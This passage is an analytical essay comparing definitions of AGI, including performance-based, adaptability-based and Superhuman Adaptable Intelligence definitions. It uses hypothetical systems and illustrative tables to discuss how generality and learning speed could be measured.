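Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five grades of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised the levels for classing every system as either narrow or general. Five grades are an improvement because they can distinguish a system that does half of all tasks from one that does a single task, but testers would still need an agreed list of tasks to measure breadth.

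### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, reject both definitions. They sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One runs from doing tasks to learning them. The other is scope, for which they list four options:

- anything
- anything important
- anything humans can do
- anything important that humans can do.

OpenAI's charter, for example, is about doing important things that humans can do. Chollet's definition is about learning, over a human scope.

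Goldfeder and colleagues then require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. A system must be able to meet the definition in principle, anything that meets it must really be general, and there must be a clear way to measure progress. They find that every definition they examine fails at least one of these tests. In their view, universal intelligence and the levels of AGI are not feasible because no system with finite resources could perform well on so many tasks. They consider Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because human abilities aren't truly general. Their table lists the charter's sentence twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess.

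The feasibility argument is weak, partly because one skill can cover many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. But someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply endlessly many pairs of numbers without having practised each pair. The levels also require good performance on most tasks people do, not on infinitely many. Universal intelligence does cover infinitely many environments, but it sets no pass mark, and it can rank systems even if none of them can reach the top of the scale.

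The consistency argument is mostly about the word "general". Chollet could answer it just by renaming his measure "human-range learning efficiency". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field. They have a point, since people who think of human abilities as general may not think to build systems with other abilities. But the effect of the wording is no reason to prefer one measure over another.

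Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that could learn to exceed humans at everything humans do and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

SAI's proponents describe it as an embrace of specialisation, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This seems to conflict with a definition that covers any human task. Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skill programs it produces could reconcile the two, since a single learner could produce one specialist for proteins and another for laundry. But that learner would have a very wide scope, so the proposal still requires generality in the learner.

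Goldfeder and colleagues consider Chollet's definition the most similar to SAI, but disagree with his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. They argue that systems can surpass people without imitating them, for example by playing against themselves. This is true, but to show that a system exceeds humans at a task, testers must still measure how well humans do it.

### Are human brains general?

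The claim that human intelligence is specialised caused a public argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's claim on a podcast that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. He gave chess as an example, since people have too little memory to search through many possible moves and play far worse than computers.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns. But he argued that a general system, like a Turing machine (an idealised universal computer), could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess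 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

According to The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?*, Elon Musk responded "Demis is right", while LeCun said he mainly objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They say that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, limited time, memory and attention let people handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

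Each side's standard hardly distinguishes one system from another. Suppose a machine tries every possible program in order of length until one solves the problem. It is general in Hassabis's sense, because with unlimited time and memory, and a way to check each answer, it could solve any computable problem. But it learns almost nothing in practice. If the shortest solution is 100 bits long and the machine tries a billion programs per second, going through all the 100-bit programs takes about 40 trillion years.

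The share of all possible problems that a system can handle is no more useful as a measure. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and a rule for sorting them into two groups can put each pattern in either group, so there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) such rules. All the computers on Earth could store only a tiny fraction of them, and nearly all are arbitrary lists that nobody would want to learn. By this measure, a person, a fly and a supercomputer are almost equally narrow.

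Neither standard allows a useful comparison, because one assumes unlimited resources, which removes the time limit, and the other counts all problems equally, which gives nearly all the weight to useless ones. If the two sides agreed on a task distribution and a budget, they could test how general people are. Hassabis's concession about specialisation suggests they might not disagree much about the result.

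### Speed of learning as a metric

Goldfeder and colleagues claim that adaptability definitions have a clear metric, speed of learning, while performance definitions require testers to check an ever-growing list of tasks. But learning speed depends on the task, the standard the system has to reach and where it starts. The table gives invented figures for the hours of practice two systems need to reach different human standards.

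| | Median translator | Best translator | Median delivery planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| System B | 20 | 100 | 30 |

System A reaches the median translator's level faster than System B, but B reaches the best translator's level faster. B also learns planning faster. With equal weights, the average time to reach the median level in translation and planning is 30 hours for A and 25 for B. If translation had three quarters of the weight, A would have the lower average, at 20 hours to B's 22.5.

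Goldfeder and colleagues leave these choices open. Their definition covers tasks outside the human domain only if those tasks have "utility", a term they don't define. They say that the exact definition is largely separate from their arguments. That is true of their argument that adaptability matters, but their claim to have a clear metric depends on the definition, because the metric needs weights. "Exceeding humans" is also unclear, since it could mean exceeding the median person, the median professional or the best in the world.

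Learning time also depends on what a system can already do. System A might have reached the median so quickly because its developers had already trained it on related languages for thousands of hours. A system that already translates better than anyone needs no practice. Counting its learning time as zero would treat existing skill as perfect adaptability, and leaving the task out for that system would mean comparing systems on different tasks.

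Averaging speeds or learning times also has the problems described earlier. Testers can avoid these problems by setting a time limit and counting successes, but then they are measuring performance after a fixed amount of practice.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a good argument that lists of skills go out of date. A measurement of learning speed may remain useful after the tested tasks have disappeared, if learning the new ones is similar. This is a reason to measure learning as well as existing skill, but it doesn't show that learning is easier to measure.

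### Why no single definition seems sufficient

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts definitions of AGI into four families and finds a weakness in each.

| Family | What makes a system an AGI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task breadth | It can do any intellectual task that people can | The list never ends, and a large collection of narrow skills can come close |
| Task transfer | It can learn any intellectual task that people can, from a reasonable amount of experience | It is unclear whether prompting, further training or complete retraining counts as learning |
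| Capability ensemble | It has abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory | The list is never complete, and the abilities may not add up to general intelligence |
| Unifying mechanism | It has one underlying mechanism, such as a universal method of inference | The mechanism is often impossible to compute or test |

The charter and the levels of AGI mostly belong to the first family and SAI to the second. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten domains belongs to the third, and a definition built on AIXI would belong to the fourth.

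Kriuk concludes that no family of definitions works alone, that a working definition would have to combine them, and that the field has not yet produced one. This is a little too pessimistic, because Majumdar's axioms already combine breadth with adaptation and transfer. But anyone using a combined definition still has to choose the tasks, the required scores and the amount of practice.

Kriuk proposes a stage before AGI, called Artificial Adaptive Intelligence, instead of attempting a combination. A system qualifies to the extent that it works well on many tasks without people choosing its settings, such as the size of a neural network or how it trains. One version of Kriuk's adaptivity index is, in effect, the weighted share of settings that the system chooses for itself.

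This index also depends on how the tester divides up the settings. With equal weights, a system that chooses two of its four settings scores 0.5. If the tester splits one of the two chosen settings into five, the same system chooses six out of eight and scores 0.75. Kriuk accepts that the index is relative to a stated list of settings. Weights could correct for the splitting, but someone has to choose them. A system could also choose all its settings and still learn slowly.

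The proposal draws attention to who does the adapting. When a company notices that its model fails at a new kind of task and retrains it, the model improves, but people do much of the work. Kriuk would call such a model narrow, however many tasks it can do. But if the company's engineers count as part of the system, the system adapts fairly well.

### Four imagined systems

We compare four hypothetical systems on a list of 100 kinds of cognitive work. For simplicity, we say a system does a task well if it does it better than 99% of skilled people, and we treat this as exceeding humans under every definition.

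- The lookup table stores a good response to every situation that can arise in 95 of the tasks, and nothing else.
- The fast learner has no knowledge at the start, but learns to do any task well in one day and remembers it afterwards.
- The fixed expert does 95 tasks well through general reasoning, but never improves at anything.
- The learning expert does the same 95 tasks well and learns any other task in a day.

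The verdicts in the table apply to the first day and are based on the assumption that the levels of AGI require a system to pass 90 of the 100 tasks.

| | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI, learning optional | Levels of AGI, learning compulsory | SAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fast learner | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed expert | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Learning expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

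Every definition accepts the learning expert. The two performance definitions depend only on what a system can do, so they also accept the lookup table unless they require learning. Nobody could build such a table for open-ended work. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and no memory could hold responses to even these short messages.

Morris and colleagues would have another defence, because they want a living benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. After 20 new tasks, the lookup table would pass 95 out of 120, or 79%, and lose its status. The fixed expert might keep its status if general reasoning were enough for most of the new tasks. Adding tasks can therefore reveal that a system was unprepared without showing whether it learns.

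The fast learner is the only system that meets the SAI definition but not the charter's. This disagreement would be short-lived if the fast learner learned one task a day, since it would know more than half of the list after 51 days and all of it after 100. From then on, it would be at least as capable as the learning expert was on its first day. The fixed expert would still be failing at the same five tasks.

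Some researchers think current models partly resemble the fixed expert. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, would probably have called today's models AGI seven years ago, but thinks they still can't learn from experience. He presumably means learning that lasts and accumulates, since the models clearly learn new games within a test.

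### Can either idea replace the other?

A tester can turn many adaptability measures into performance measures by extending each task to include the practice. For example, a system might play 100 practice rounds of a new game, followed by ten scored rounds. The practice rounds, the scored rounds and the scoring rule are then one task, "learn this game in 100 rounds". If a test consists of such tasks, a system's expected performance on the test also measures how well the system learns.

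The disagreement is then partly about how much weight to give learning tasks. If their total weight is 0.1, a system that can't learn but does everything else perfectly may still score 0.9. An adaptability definition gives learning tasks all the weight, while the charter doesn't mention them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) shows how a performance framework can avoid hiding this gap in an average. It divides human cognition into ten faculties, including learning. For each faculty, testers would compare a system with a broad sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and then publish all ten results as a profile. A system that couldn't learn would fall below the median person on learning, whatever its other results. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests of learning are still lacking, which is the main obstacle to using the framework.

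However, this approach doesn't work for every adaptability measure. Suppose two systems start a test with the same skills and the same way of learning, but one learned chess from ten games and the other from ten million. They will behave identically on every later task, including learning tasks, so no performance measure that starts with the test can distinguish them. Chollet's formula would distinguish them if testers applied it starting before either system had seen chess. Transfer also depends on more than a system's own behaviour, because measuring it requires a comparison with learning the task from scratch.

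Adaptability is not the same thing as performance, even though testers can observe it only through scores. People read the temperature from the height of the mercury in a thermometer, but temperature isn't a height. Similarly, a score on a familiar task may be evidence of how a system would do after practice on an unfamiliar one, but it isn't the adaptability itself. The lookup table and the learning expert have equal scores on the original list but very different prospects on new tasks.

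Once both sides have written down their tasks, they disagree only on how much learning should count compared with existing skill, and on whether it matters how a system got its skills. Measurements alone can't settle either question, because the answers depend on what the definition is for.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Performance matters most for short-term economic forecasts. An employer wants to know whether a system can do the accounts, not how efficiently it learned accounting. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of complete workflows can inform decisions about using a system and help predict economic effects, and that tests of cognitive faculties can't replace these workflow tests.

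Such forecasts should also include time and cost. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and its predecessor 65.7%, according to Business Standard. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor 75, a difference that could matter more to an employer than the seven-point gain in score.

Learning becomes more important over several years because jobs change. Suppose new tasks replace a tenth of existing ones each year, and a system with fixed skills can do 90% of today's tasks but none of the new ones. After five years, it could do 53% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9⁵). Developers can prevent this decline by retraining the system, so a forecaster needs to know how well the system learns by itself and how quickly and cheaply developers can retrain it.

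A laboratory choosing between two learning methods should measure their adaptability. If one method has had ten times as much training data, it may score higher because of the data rather than its design. The laboratory should give both methods the same data and computing power, then measure how quickly they learn new tasks.

The harness, meaning the software around the model, should also be the same. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing complete systems, including their tools, although a model's measured intelligence then depends partly on its harness. Testing complete systems makes sense for someone choosing a product, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which learning method is better.

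**Unfamiliar situations.** Adaptability, in the sense of learning quickly, helps in an unfamiliar situation only if there is time to practise. A robot sorting unfamiliar parcels may get a hundred attempts, but a driverless car may get only one chance to avoid an unfamiliar obstacle. The most relevant measure for the car is its performance on the first attempt at tasks unlike those in its training. Even then, an average would not be enough, because a car that hit one in every hundred such obstacles would still have an excellent score.
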